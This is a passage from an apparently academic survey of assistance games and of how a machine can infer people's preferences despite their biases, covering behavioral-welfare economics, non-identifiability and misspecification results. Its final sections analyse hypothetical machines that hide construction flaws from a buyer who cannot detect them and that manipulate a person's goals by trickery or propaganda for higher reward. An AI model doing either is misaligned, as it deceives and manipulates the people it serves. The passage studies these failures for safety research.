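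The rule never overrides a choice that it counts, so it cannot identify any of those choices as mistakes. Economists can leave out choices that people made while confused or manipulated, but Bernheim and Rangel ask them to justify each omission. For example, an economist might ignore what workers do under any default and count only what they choose when their employer requires them to decide. This gives a clear answer, but only because she has already decided that doing nothing does not express a preference.

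In 2015, Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov applied this approach to 401(k) plans. They estimated models in which defaults affect workers' choices through the effort of opting out, procrastination, inattention or anchoring (the tendency to stay close to a suggested number). The best default, how much it helped and how much ambiguity remained all depended on the explanation and on which choices they counted as evidence of workers' preferences.

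### Learning about mistakes from easier choices

In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that economists need assumptions of this kind even when people are perfectly rational. Suppose someone chooses candy over an apple. She might be happier if only the apple were available, because the candy tempts her. An economist could try to find out by letting her remove the candy in advance. But she may hate admitting that she can't resist it, and so always keep it available. She would then make the same choices as someone who simply prefers candy, even though she would be happier if someone else took the candy away.

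Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that an option is worth the same to a person whatever else she could have chosen, but they cannot test that assumption by observing her choices. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* discusses the same difficulty for people who feel guilt, pride or anxiety about choosing. For such a person, getting an apple she chose is a different outcome from getting the same apple because somebody else chose it for her, so an assistant that chooses on her behalf changes the outcome.

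Kőszegi and Rabin think the assumptions needed to tell preferences from mistakes are often mild. Their paper *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) shows how a reasonable assumption can let choices reveal both. They first look for a choice where it is obvious what the person wants, and use it to learn what mistakes she makes. They then allow for those mistakes when it is less obvious what she wants.

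In their example, a person bets on a coin that has just come up heads three times. She can take a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails on the next toss, but she prefers one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. If she cares only about her average winnings, she must think that the chance of heads is below 46 percent. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and before any tosses she takes the better bet. So she seems to believe that after a run of one result the other is due, an error known as the gambler's fallacy. This conclusion assumes that she values money equally whether the next toss is heads or tails.

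Then the prizes change to fruit. After three heads, she chooses between two gambles. The first gives her four apples for heads and four oranges for tails, and the second gives her five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She chooses the first. With a fair coin, the second is better for anyone who likes both fruits, so an economist who assumed she understood coins could not explain her choice. But if she thinks tails is due, she chose to get oranges on the outcome she thinks is more likely, so she must like oranges more. If she thinks the chance of heads is 30 percent, she must value an orange at more than about 1.8 apples.

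Retirement plans offer a few choices that are just as clear. American workers older than 59½ can often withdraw their savings without a penalty, so they can contribute enough to get their employer's full matching payment and then take out all the money. In 2011, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian studied seven companies and found that at the average company, 36 percent of eligible workers over that age failed to get the full match, losing an average of 1.6 percent of their pay. Almost anyone would call this a mistake. It suggests that some younger workers also stay out of their plans by mistake, but only if the same inertia affects both groups.

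### No rational person inside

In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to the whole search for preferences hidden behind mistakes. They argued that behavioral economists imagine a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell and expect to find its consistent preferences by removing the shell's effects. Psychologists have not found such an agent.

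One of their examples is a cafeteria customer who takes cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. With perfect knowledge, attention, reasoning and willpower, he would know exactly how the cake would taste and what it would do to his health. But he might still feel more like having cake when he saw it first, and that would not be a logical error. So even without his limitations, his preference might depend on the order of the food. Similarly, a worker with perfect reasoning could calculate how much money each contribution rate would give her at age 70, but she could not calculate how much to care about being 70.

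The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct particular errors without believing in an inner agent. If a man buys the wrong medicine because he misread the label, we only need to know what he was trying to buy. This works well for mistakes about facts, but it does not help with the cafeteria customer, who has no false beliefs to correct.

Bernheim and Rangel also avoid the inner agent, because they define welfare by choices and treat preferences as a tool for predicting choices. Their rule does not rank cake against fruit for this customer. Kőszegi and Rabin would instead compare the situations. If a measure of happiness showed that he was better off with fruit at the front, the cafeteria could put it there without deciding whether choosing cake was a mistake. The measure would have to be reliable.

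Sugden's alternative is to give people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. Both retirement defaults do about equally well by that standard, since workers can choose any rate under either. The standard is better suited to a government writing rules for markets than to an assistant that a worker has asked to choose her contribution rate.

### Three explanations of the same behavior

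A machine that tries to learn both a person's goals and her mistakes has the same difficulty as the economists. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner", a rule that turns rewards into behavior. The planner includes all her biases and corresponds to the human model in an assistance game. They assume that the machine is given her exact behavior in every situation and only has to explain it.

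Suppose she always drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening.

| Explanation | Her reward | Her planner | What the machine should bring in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | R: 1 for coffee in the morning or tea in the evening, 0 otherwise | Picks the drink with the highest reward | Coffee |
| Anti-rational | −R: −1 for coffee in the morning or tea in the evening, 0 otherwise | Picks the drink with the lowest reward | Tea |
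| Habit | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed routine whatever the reward | Either drink |

All three explanations predict her behavior perfectly, so by Bayes' rule, watching her does not change their relative probabilities. Her behavior rules out no reward function, because any reward can be combined with a planner that ignores it and follows the routine. If the best drink is worth 1 and the worst is worth −1, the machine can lose at most 2 by bringing the wrong one. A machine that cannot tell which is which can protect itself only by tossing a coin, and it then loses 1 on average. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a more general result that a machine could lose at least half of the maximum whatever strategy it adopts.

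Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that this does not solve the problem. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any explanation contains a complete description of her behavior, because applying its planner to its reward produces that behavior.
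2. A short addition turns a description of her behavior into the rational explanation (give her a reward for whatever she does) or the habit explanation (ignore rewards and repeat what she does). If the shortest explanation takes 1,000 bits and the additions take 50, both of these take at most 1,050.
3. Another short addition reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner. So every explanation has an opposite that is about as simple.

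The true explanation might be that she prefers tea in the morning but is too sleepy to look for it. A program that represents this explanation has to describe her sleepiness and how it affects her. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the shortest ones, because it has to specify many biases in detail. For example, it would have to include how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for wine, and why it affects what she will pay for chocolate more.

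### Which assumptions are enough

Parts of this argument are less firm than the paper's title suggests. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single digit. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has managed to define. They also only conjecture that reasonable explanations are long.

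Small differences in length may matter too. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If reversing the two signs adds ten bits, R starts out about a thousand times as probable as −R. But the habit explanation has the same advantage over the sleepy tea-lover if the tea-lover's program is only ten bits longer.

The result applies only to a machine that has no other assumptions about people. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. They conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned by observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. Researchers have several candidate assumptions to build into a machine.

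To rule out the anti-rational explanation, we need only assume that people choose what they want more often than the opposite. The noisily rational model includes this assumption at every finite noise level above zero, but it also treats a consistent mistake as a preference. Suppose a machine assigns a 90 percent probability to a worker being better off contributing 6 percent than 3, and whichever rate is better is worth 1 more to her each month. If the machine assumes she makes a new, noisy choice each month with β = 1, then after she spends a year at the 3 percent default, it assigns a probability of more than 99.9 percent to 3 being better. If it also assumes an even chance that she never looks at her plan, the probability that 6 is better stays at about 90 percent.

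Researchers can also teach a machine about a person's mistakes using tasks in which they know what she wants. Mindermann and Armstrong mention promising early work of this kind, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors. The method resembles Kőszegi and Rabin's use of bets to interpret choices of fruit. It assumes she makes the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, but someone careful with money may be careless about food.

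Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. A worker who never studies her retirement plan may have sensibly decided that it would take too long. Mindermann and Armstrong had considered related ideas and doubted they would be enough. A bias may have been an efficient shortcut when humans were evolving, but to infer a person's goals from that, researchers would have to assume that those goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

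The machine could also ask her. But her answer is also behavior, so the machine has to make assumptions about when to believe it. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions and that people overlook their own biases. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in Allais's gambles. Their subjects disagreed, and some changed their minds after reading arguments for the other side.

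So a machine can reject the stranger explanations using assumptions that almost everyone accepts, such as that people usually pursue what they want. Those assumptions do not help much with the worker at the 3 percent default, because economists who share them still disagree about her.

### Options that people cannot compare

All these methods assume there is a fact about what a person wants, even if it is hard to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and a person may have no preference between two options when her values conflict.

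Suppose a worker can either save for retirement or spend the money on care for her mother, and cannot say which she prefers. If the options were equally good, adding $100 to her retirement account would make her prefer saving. If she still can't decide, the options are incomparable for her, and her preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent incomplete preferences, because it gives each option a number, and one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another.

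Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should use learned reward functions only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale. They think a general assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people it affects. These standards would settle some questions that preferences leave open, such as when to keep a secret. But a good assistant presumably tries to help the person it works for, so it would still have to distinguish what she wants from her mistakes.

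Hadfield-Menell suggests that θ could stand for a person's welfare rather than her momentary wants, which answers part of this criticism. But Mindermann and Armstrong's result implies that behavior alone cannot reveal how such a θ is linked to what she does. A welfare-based θ also does not settle the choice between saving and care if their contributions to her life have no common measure.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues more broadly from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Assistance games assume that a person's values take the form of a utility function, and Spizzirri calls this assumption "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". Engineers could instead keep a separate score for each value and rank one option above another only if it is at least as good on every score and better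 on at least one. Spizzirri replies that the machine must still choose among the options that no other option outranks. It can use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and he thinks asking about each decision would take too much human time.

His reply is weaker for a personal assistant than for a public system. The worker herself has to choose between saving and care, and if neither is worse for her, neither choice is wrong. Her assistant would need to ask her only about options like these. But Spizzirri also discusses a system that moderates online content and has to balance free expression against users' safety. An arbitrary choice there decides which people lose something important, and they may reasonably demand a justification. The argument also depends on Berlin's view, which is influential but disputed. Spizzirri rejects only those formal descriptions of values that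 stop changing in response to what happens when a machine uses them.

Incomplete preferences also explain the result of Benavoli and colleagues mentioned earlier, that a person can look error-prone to a machine only because she has to choose between options she cannot compare. She may choose differently each time, and a machine that assumes complete preferences treats the variation as error.

The worker's decision shows how this can happen. Suppose she chooses repeatedly between pairs of three options: saving, saving plus $100, and care. She always chooses saving plus $100 over saving alone, but when care is one of the options, she chooses it half the time. In the noisily rational model, her even choices between care and each kind of saving imply that all three options have the same value. At every noise level, the model therefore predicts that she will turn down the extra $100 half the time,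 which she never does.

This matters for the off switch, because a machine has less reason to defer to someone it models as error-prone. Benavoli and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that preferences are complete. They observe that developers who train chatbots on people's comparisons usually make raters choose between two answers, so a rater cannot say that they are incomparable. If the worker could say so, the machine would learn that saving without the $100 is worse than saving with it, but would not rank care against either. Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives the same partial ranking from the worker's forced choices.

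Benavoli and colleagues also drop a second standard assumption, that a large enough amount of one good can outweigh any other. In their design, an instruction to shut down takes priority over any amount of value from the machine's task, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before considering later ones. They acknowledge that this priority would be hard for a machine to learn from people's choices.

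A machine that allows for incomplete preferences still has to interpret the worker's choices. She might have a definite preference between saving and care but find it so hard to work out that she chooses almost at random. She would still easily recognize the extra $100 as an improvement, so her choices would look the same as if the options were incomparable. The machine could help her work out which option she prefers only if she does have a preference between them.

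## How much harm a slightly wrong model of people does

Suppose the worker has a definite preference, and her machine starts with assumptions that could let it infer that preference. Some of those assumptions will still be a little wrong, because nobody has a complete theory of how people's goals produce their behavior. AI researchers call this misspecification, meaning that the true process is not among the possibilities the model includes. They disagree about whether a machine with a nearly correct model of people will also be nearly correct about what a person wants.

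### From a wrong model to a wrong decision

A woman can spend each evening watching a film, which is worth 6 to her right away, or practicing the piano, which is worth 7 to her but only later. She has the present bias described earlier, with k = 0.8, so when evening comes she acts as if practice were worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. With a noise level of β = 1, she practices on 40 percent of evenings.

Suppose a machine has the correct value of films to her but assumes she has no present bias. It infers from her behavior that practice is worth 5.6 to her. If it then books her evenings for the next month, it books films, and she loses 1 in long-run utility every evening. Watching her for longer would not help, because an unbiased person who valued practice at 5.6 would behave the same way. But its estimate of her bias doesn't have to be exact. If it assumed k = 0.9, it would infer that practice is worth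 5.6/0.9 = 6.2 and book practice.

The size of her bias also determines how often the machine makes the wrong choice, which happens only when the true value of practice is between 6 and 6/k. If practice were worth 9 to her, the model that treats her as unbiased would estimate 7.2, and the machine would still choose practice. The table assumes that the value of practice is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.

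| Her actual k | Values of practice that lead to the wrong booking | Largest loss per evening | Average loss per evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 to 6.67 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 6 to 7.5 | 1.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 6 to 12 | 6.00 | 1.50 |

For small biases, the average loss grows roughly with the square of the bias, as it did for near-rational firms. This is reassuring only if the machine uses what it has learned just for the same small decision. If it also sells her piano because she seems to prefer films, she loses 1 on every evening she would have played.

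### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether the error in an inferred reward can be bounded by the error in the human model. They measured the error in the reward parameter θ rather than the harm from acting on it, because a small error in θ can have large effects in some situations and a designer may not know where the machine will operate.

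Their first theorem shows that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, a human model can be almost perfect and still lead to an error in θ close to the largest possible. In their example, a person picks a point on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ determines which end she prefers. The machine sees her pick 1 and infers that she prefers the high end. She actually prefers the low end, but she greatly overvalues a region around 1 so narrow that she would almost never pick a point in it. The machine's model of her is therefore very accurate overall, but wrong about the one action the machine saw.

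Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, since someone has to place the bias exactly where the data are. Their second theorem rules them out with an extra condition and gives a limit:

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how far the model's probabilities for her actions are from the true ones, averaged over the situations she meets. The number c measures how sharply her behavior changes with θ, and the theorem requires it to be above zero everywhere. If the woman practiced on 99.9 percent of evenings, her behavior would hardly change with the value of practice, so c would be close to zero and the formula would allow a large error.

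Roughly, the condition means that once a rising θ has made an action less attractive, a further rise cannot make it attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it, in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also applied the theorem to shortsighted people, whose discount factor is lower than the machine assumes. The limit on D is proportional to the difference between the two discount factors, but it can be very loose. If there are two actions, rewards are at most 1, and a person discounts by 0.98 a step while the machine assumes 0.99, the formula allows D to be as high as 200. By comparison, a model that gives a fair coin a 99.9 percent chance of landing heads has a D of only about 2.8. So for patient people the formula guarantees almost nothing, though the actual error may be small.

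Their experiments were more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer one worth 1, with a 30 percent chance that any step went astray. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others were shortsighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the error in the machine's model of the person. Hong and colleagues then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, treated it as the true human, and gradually shifted the machine's model from a near-perfect player toward this imitation. As they did, the machine's estimate of where the players were trying to land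 improved steadily.

In each of these tests, the machine had to infer only one number. When it has to infer several, errors can also combine in ways that make them hard to detect.

### A small error about patience

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the error by comparing how two reward functions rank all possible plans. The distance is 0 if the rankings agree, 1 if they are exactly opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They object to measuring the distance between the reward values themselves, because a person who values coffee over tea by 0.001 would then seem very close to a person who values tea over coffee by 0.001, although the two want opposite things.

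By this measure, a machine that is even slightly wrong about a person's discount factor has no guarantee of getting closer than 0.5, because very different rewards can produce the same behavior. Suppose two people, Carla and Dan, can each go straight to a destination, which is worth 1, or take a two-step detour. The right discount factor for judging their welfare is 0.90, but both act on 0.89.

| | Reward for first step | Reward for second step | What the detour is worth (0.90) | Value they act on (0.89) |
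|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| Dan | −90 | 102 | 1.80 | 0.78 |

A machine that assumes they discount correctly treats the last column as correct. It is almost exactly right about Carla, but it sends Dan straight to the destination when the detour would have been better for him by 0.80. Skalse and Abate prove that cases like Dan's exist in any environment where actions make a difference, whether the person is otherwise noisily or perfectly rational.

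These cases require large rewards that nearly cancel. If Dan's discount factor were off by only 0.001, his rewards would have to be about ten times larger, such as −900 and 1,002, for the machine to make the same mistake. A designer who could rule out such rewards would be much safer. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the possible rewards in this way, but point out that the person's true reward must be among those that remain. But some ordinary decisions are a little like Dan's, such as whether to take a long training course, which has large drawbacks at the start and large benefits at the end.

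A machine can make a similar mistake if it is wrong about what a person thinks her actions will do. In another of their examples, someone moves around a grid that may be slippery. If it is, a step to the right lands her straight right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One person gains 3 from moving straight right and nothing from the diagonals. Another loses 3 from moving straight right and gains 3 from either diagonal. Both gain 1 on average from stepping right on a slippery grid, so they behave alike when they think the grid is slippery. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first wants to go right and the second does not.

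Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which behavior changes smoothly with rewards can guarantee a good inference if the observed behavior changes even slightly. But the wrong inference may do little harm. With β = 1, a person who prefers coffee to tea by 0.001 picks coffee 50.025 percent of the time, and one who prefers tea by 0.001 picks coffee 49.975 percent of the time. A tiny error in the machine's model can make it confuse the two. By Skalse and Abate's measure, its inference is then as wrong as possible, but bringing her the wrong drink reduces her reward by only 0.001.

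One kind of error, a wrong noise level, does no damage in their analysis. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proves that a noisily rational model ranks a person's plans correctly whatever noise level it assumes. Someone without present bias who values practice at 7 and a film at 6 practices on 73 percent of evenings. A machine that assumes β = 2 infers that practice is worth 8 to her, and one that assumes β = 0.5 infers 6.5, but both conclude that she prefers it. The proof assumes that the machine knows exactly how often she chooses each option. In the earlier coffee example, the machine had seen only one cup, and the assumed noise level did change which drink it brought.

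The two groups disagree partly because each leaves out what the other studies. Hong and colleagues assume that only one value of θ fits the data best, which excludes the confusion between Carla and Dan. Skalse and Abate look for the worst case and do not ask how often it occurs. Their theorem also covers only ordinary discounting. They later studied people with present bias and similar patterns in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), and found that behavior generally reveals too little about such a person's rewards to identify the best plan for her. The woman at the piano is an easy case because she faces one simple choice and the machine already knows what a film is worth to her.

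Watching a person in several environments can narrow down what they might value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) credits Haoyang Cao and colleagues with showing this in 2021 for noisy choosers. If the machine could also see how Dan responds when offered only the second step, it would learn that he values that step far more than Carla does.

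Economic models of many players can be sensitive to small errors too. *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proves that when players plan with slightly different models of the same game, arbitrarily small differences between the models can produce arbitrarily large gaps between what a player expects and what she gets. Suppose a firm's best output is 1 plus 0.99 times its rival's output, and it expects the rival to reason in the same way. It produces 100 units and expects a profit of 5,000. If the rival plans with a constant of 0.99 instead of 1, the rival produces 99 units and the first firm earns 4,901. If the firms respond to each other more strongly, with a multiplier of 0.999 instead of 0.99, the shortfall grows from 99 to 9,990, though in this example it stays at about 2 percent of the expected profit.

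### When a bias reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a bias can make a person easier to understand if the machine models the bias correctly. They simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including random noise, optimism, shortsightedness and a version of loss aversion, and varied the strength of each. In one set of tests, the simulated people moved among ten states with two actions available in each, and the machine had to work out which of 64 possible reward functions they had. After 30 observed steps, the machine had learned more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every kind of irrationality except the version of loss aversion.

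A rational person's actions can reveal less about what she wants than a shortsighted person's, because a rational person may do the same thing regardless of what she wants. In one grid world, a rational person always makes the long trip to a large reward. A shortsighted person takes a small nearby reward if she values it at all, so her route shows whether she values it.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of drivers merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. When the drivers planned 7 steps ahead, the machine's typical probability for the true reward function stayed at about 25 percent, the same as a guess. It rose to about 44 percent when they planned 5 steps ahead and 50 percent when they planned 3. However, the shortsighted drivers who cared most about speed revealed this by going off the road to overtake. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could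 learn to act shortsightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though for driving this would be safer in a simulator than on a road.

The benefit disappears when the machine's model is wrong. If the machine assumed that biased people were noisily rational, its estimates could end up worse than its initial guess. The piano example shows how. Suppose the machine initially thinks that practice is equally likely to be worth 5 or 7 to the woman. It watches her for 30 evenings, and she practices on 12 of them.

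| Machine's assumed k | Probability that practice is worth 7 |
|---|---|
| Before watching | 50% |
| 1 (no bias) | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 88% |
| 0.8 (correct) | 99.95% |

The machine with the unbiased model becomes nearly certain of the wrong answer. A machine that allows for the right kind of bias but underestimates it gets the right answer with somewhat less confidence. Chan and colleagues also found in many of their simulations that modeling the right type of bias with the wrong strength worked much better than assuming noisy rationality, as did modeling one form of shortsightedness as another. They tested only simulated people, partly because nobody can look up a real person's true reward function to check the machine's answer.

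If an approximate model is good enough, a machine might be able to learn one from data. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people in grid worlds. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, either by giving the machine her rewards in some tasks or by first assuming that she plans almost optimally. They then used the network to help infer her rewards in other tasks. Chan and colleagues report that this had very limited benefits over assuming noisy rationality, and that Shah's team blamed the network, which planned less reliably than an exact calculation. Its planning errors could offset the benefit of learning about a bias. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team also concluded that learning biases is difficult without some prior knowledge of them.

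### An assistant that real people used

The Minecraft experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues show how a human model affects the assistant trained with it. The researchers trained eight assistants, each with a different model of a human player. Two of the models pursued the reward almost optimally, three imitated recordings of people, and three combined imitation with planning. The researchers then paired every assistant with every model to see which assistants could also help players unlike the ones they had trained with.

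The assistants trained with the two reward-seeking models did worst. Those trained with the combined models did best overall, although the best imitation model predicted people's actions slightly better than any combined model. A likely reason is that small errors in imitation accumulate over a long game, so the simulated player falls behind where a real player would be, and the assistant practices in the wrong situations.

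Laidlaw and colleagues chose an assistant that had trained with a combined model and tested it with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the chosen assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the chosen assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the chosen assistant than when they built alone.

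The study shows that a developer can train a useful assistant with an imperfect human model. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the model, because no participant played with an assistant trained with a purely reward-seeking human model. The two machine assistants differed in their whole training method. The participants also had a blueprint of the house in front of them, so they knew exactly what they wanted.

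### How well models predict people

Economists have a way to measure how much a better human model could still improve. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan defined the completeness of a theory in a 2022 paper as

(error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − error of the best possible prediction)

"Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models" uses flexible methods that rely on no theory to estimate the best possible prediction. It finds that prospect theory captures about 95 percent of what is predictable about the amounts of money that people consider as good as a simple gamble. Theories of how people make up random sequences of heads and tails do far worse, capturing roughly 15 percent in a 2017 study by Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan.

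A nearly complete theory can still be inaccurate about any one person. If a naive guess has an error of 100 and the best possible prediction has an error of 60, a theory that is 95 percent complete has an error of 62. Most of the remaining error may come from differences between people. A theory that uses only the gamble to make predictions cannot capture those differences, but a personal assistant needs to learn them. Fudenberg, Liang and Wayne Gao also found that prospect theory fits a good deal of invented data fairly well, so part of its success comes from its flexibility.

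Large datasets have since revealed patterns that the older theories missed. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published people's choices in nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and used neural networks to search for better theories. In their best model, how a person values one gamble can depend on the other gamble on offer. In 2024, Tobias Thomas and colleagues found that this dataset was biased. Even when one gamble was clearly better, the online participants' choices were closer to an even split than those of people in a laboratory, which suggests the online participants chose more carelessly. A machine trained on such data might learn how people behave when they are not paying much attention.

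In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they trained to predict human choices in general, using more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models did in nearly every experiment, and it also did well when the researchers changed the story or structure of a task. Wei Liu and Nai Ding later replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give a particular answer. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, so some of its success may come from patterns in the answers rather than from the instructions.

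Ordinary language models overestimated how rational people are when Ryan Liu and colleagues tested several leading ones in 2024. When the models reasoned step by step to predict people's choices between gambles from Peterson's dataset, they expected people to follow expected value much more closely than people did. When the models were asked instead to infer what someone wanted from her choices, their answers were close to those people give, because people also tend to assume that others are rational. Newer models may do better. Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed letting a language model play the human in an assistance game, but a simulated user who is too rational could repeat the problem they found with reward-seeking players in Minecraft.

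### When better prediction helps

Predicting a person's choices better helps an assistant only if doing so separates explanations that call for different help. In the piano example, the unbiased model with a value of 5.6 predicts the woman's evenings perfectly, yet the machine still books the wrong activity. As with the exercise class, an assistant can tell the two explanations apart by looking at plans made in advance. When she chooses on Monday what to do on Thursday, she picks practice 69 percent of the time, while an unbiased person who valued practice at 5.6 would pick it only 40 percent of the time.

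A machine can also limit the harm by giving advice that the person is free to reject. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, simulated an assistant that learns a person's goals and biases while it advises her. In one test, a manager who consistently over- or underestimated demand decided how much of three products to make over 50 periods. She scored 123.7 on average on her own, and a machine that watched her for a while and then took over scored 165.6. With only advice from a machine, she scored 185.5, close to the 187.6 of a machine that knew her goals from the start. Assistants that inferred her bias also did better than versions that assumed she was an optimist, a pessimist or unbiased.

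The assistant had to learn the simulated manager's goals and biases, but its model of how she responds to advice was otherwise exactly right. De Peuter and Kaski did not test a wrong model, though they say a perfect model of a human is unlikely. A person's right to refuse advice also gives her little protection against a mistake that comes from her own bias. For example, if the machine suggests a film in the evening, the woman at the piano will usually accept.

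De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with a very accurate model of a person could use it to exploit her biases and weaken her control. For example, an assistant that has learned that she chooses practice on Mondays and films in the evening could time its question to get a particular answer.

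## Explaining people and building a machine that serves them

Economists mostly use models of people to explain or predict behavior, while the machine in an assistance game uses its model to decide how to treat someone. This difference makes some errors more dangerous for the machine than they were for economists, and others easier to fix.

### An assumption inside the machine

When an economist wrongly assumes that shoppers are rational, another economist can find the assumption in the paper and change it. Researchers who work on assistance games use the rational agent both in their own thinking about the machine and as the machine's model of a person. They can revise their own thinking whenever they like, but the machine can revise its model only if they have given it a way to do so.

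Bayes' rule only moves probability among the possibilities that the designers included, so it cannot correct for a bias they left out. The earlier machine assumed no present bias and became almost certain that practicing the piano was worth 5 to a woman, when it was worth 7. Suppose its designers had given a probability of 1 percent to the correct bias, k = 0.8. If she keeps practicing on 40 percent of evenings, the machine's probability for the right value is only 3.5 percent after 30 evenings, but it reaches 81 percent after 150 and more than 99.9 percent after 300. Over the same evenings, the original machine only becomes more certain of the wrong value. Including the correct bias works here because practice can be worth only 5 or 7 in this example. If it could also be worth 5.6, an unbiased person who valued it at 5.6 might behave the same way, and watching for longer would not help.

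Spizzirri raises a related objection, that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. An assistance game allows for only the first kind of uncertainty.

Defenders of assistance games reply that every model of people will be wrong somewhere, so critics should explain what harm a particular error would do. They also think the rational agent is part of the current mathematics and could be replaced by a looser model, since people can help a tree by watering it and removing parasites without a theory of what trees want. But a gardener already knows what a healthy tree looks like, and a machine that helps a person has no equally simple standard.

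### Choosing where the model is wrong

A theory that is right on average is good enough for many economic purposes, but it may not be for a machine that picks whichever plan its model rates highest, because a plan can get a high rating by mistake. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize (the winner's curse).

Suppose every plan is really worth 0 to the user, and the machine's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the estimate for the plan it chooses is too high.

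| Plans the machine compares | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

A machine with an accurate estimate of how large its errors are can allow for this, as a rational bidder would, but not for a kind of error that its model leaves out.

An example from early discussions of CIRL shows how much that can matter. A machine will build ten houses for a buyer. If it builds openly, 80 percent are sound and worth 10 each, and she rejects the rest, which are then worth 0. It could instead hide any flaws. In the machine's model, she is equally likely to approve of this, which would make each house she accepts worth 11, or to object, which would make each one worth −100. The model also assumes that a buyer who objects would notice the deception and reject the house.

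Building openly is worth 10 × 8 = 80 on average. Hiding flaws once, to see how she reacts, appears to be worth more, at 91 on average. If she approves, the machine can go on hiding flaws and earn 110. If she objects, it loses one sale and then earns 9 × 8 = 72 by building openly. But a real buyer can't see hidden flaws, so she accepts the house even if she would object to them. The machine infers that she approves and keeps hiding them, and the ten houses cost her 1,000.

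### Changing the person

The buyer in that example wants the same thing throughout. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Stuart Armstrong considers a machine that can change what a person pursues, for instance by tricking her, drugging her or showing her effective propaganda. The machine can do this only at the start, before anything is at stake.

Suppose she will pursue music if the machine leaves her alone and films if it manipulates her. The machine expects to earn 7 an evening by helping with music, or 10 by helping with films. Armstrong considers three ways for it to interpret her behavior:

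- It can treat music as her true goal and anything she does after manipulation as irrational. But behavior alone cannot establish this, as he and Mindermann showed. A machine that could already recognize manipulation would not have the problem.
- It can accept whichever goal she ends up with. No single θ in CIRL then describes her, and the machine in effect chooses her goal. It chooses films, because they earn more.
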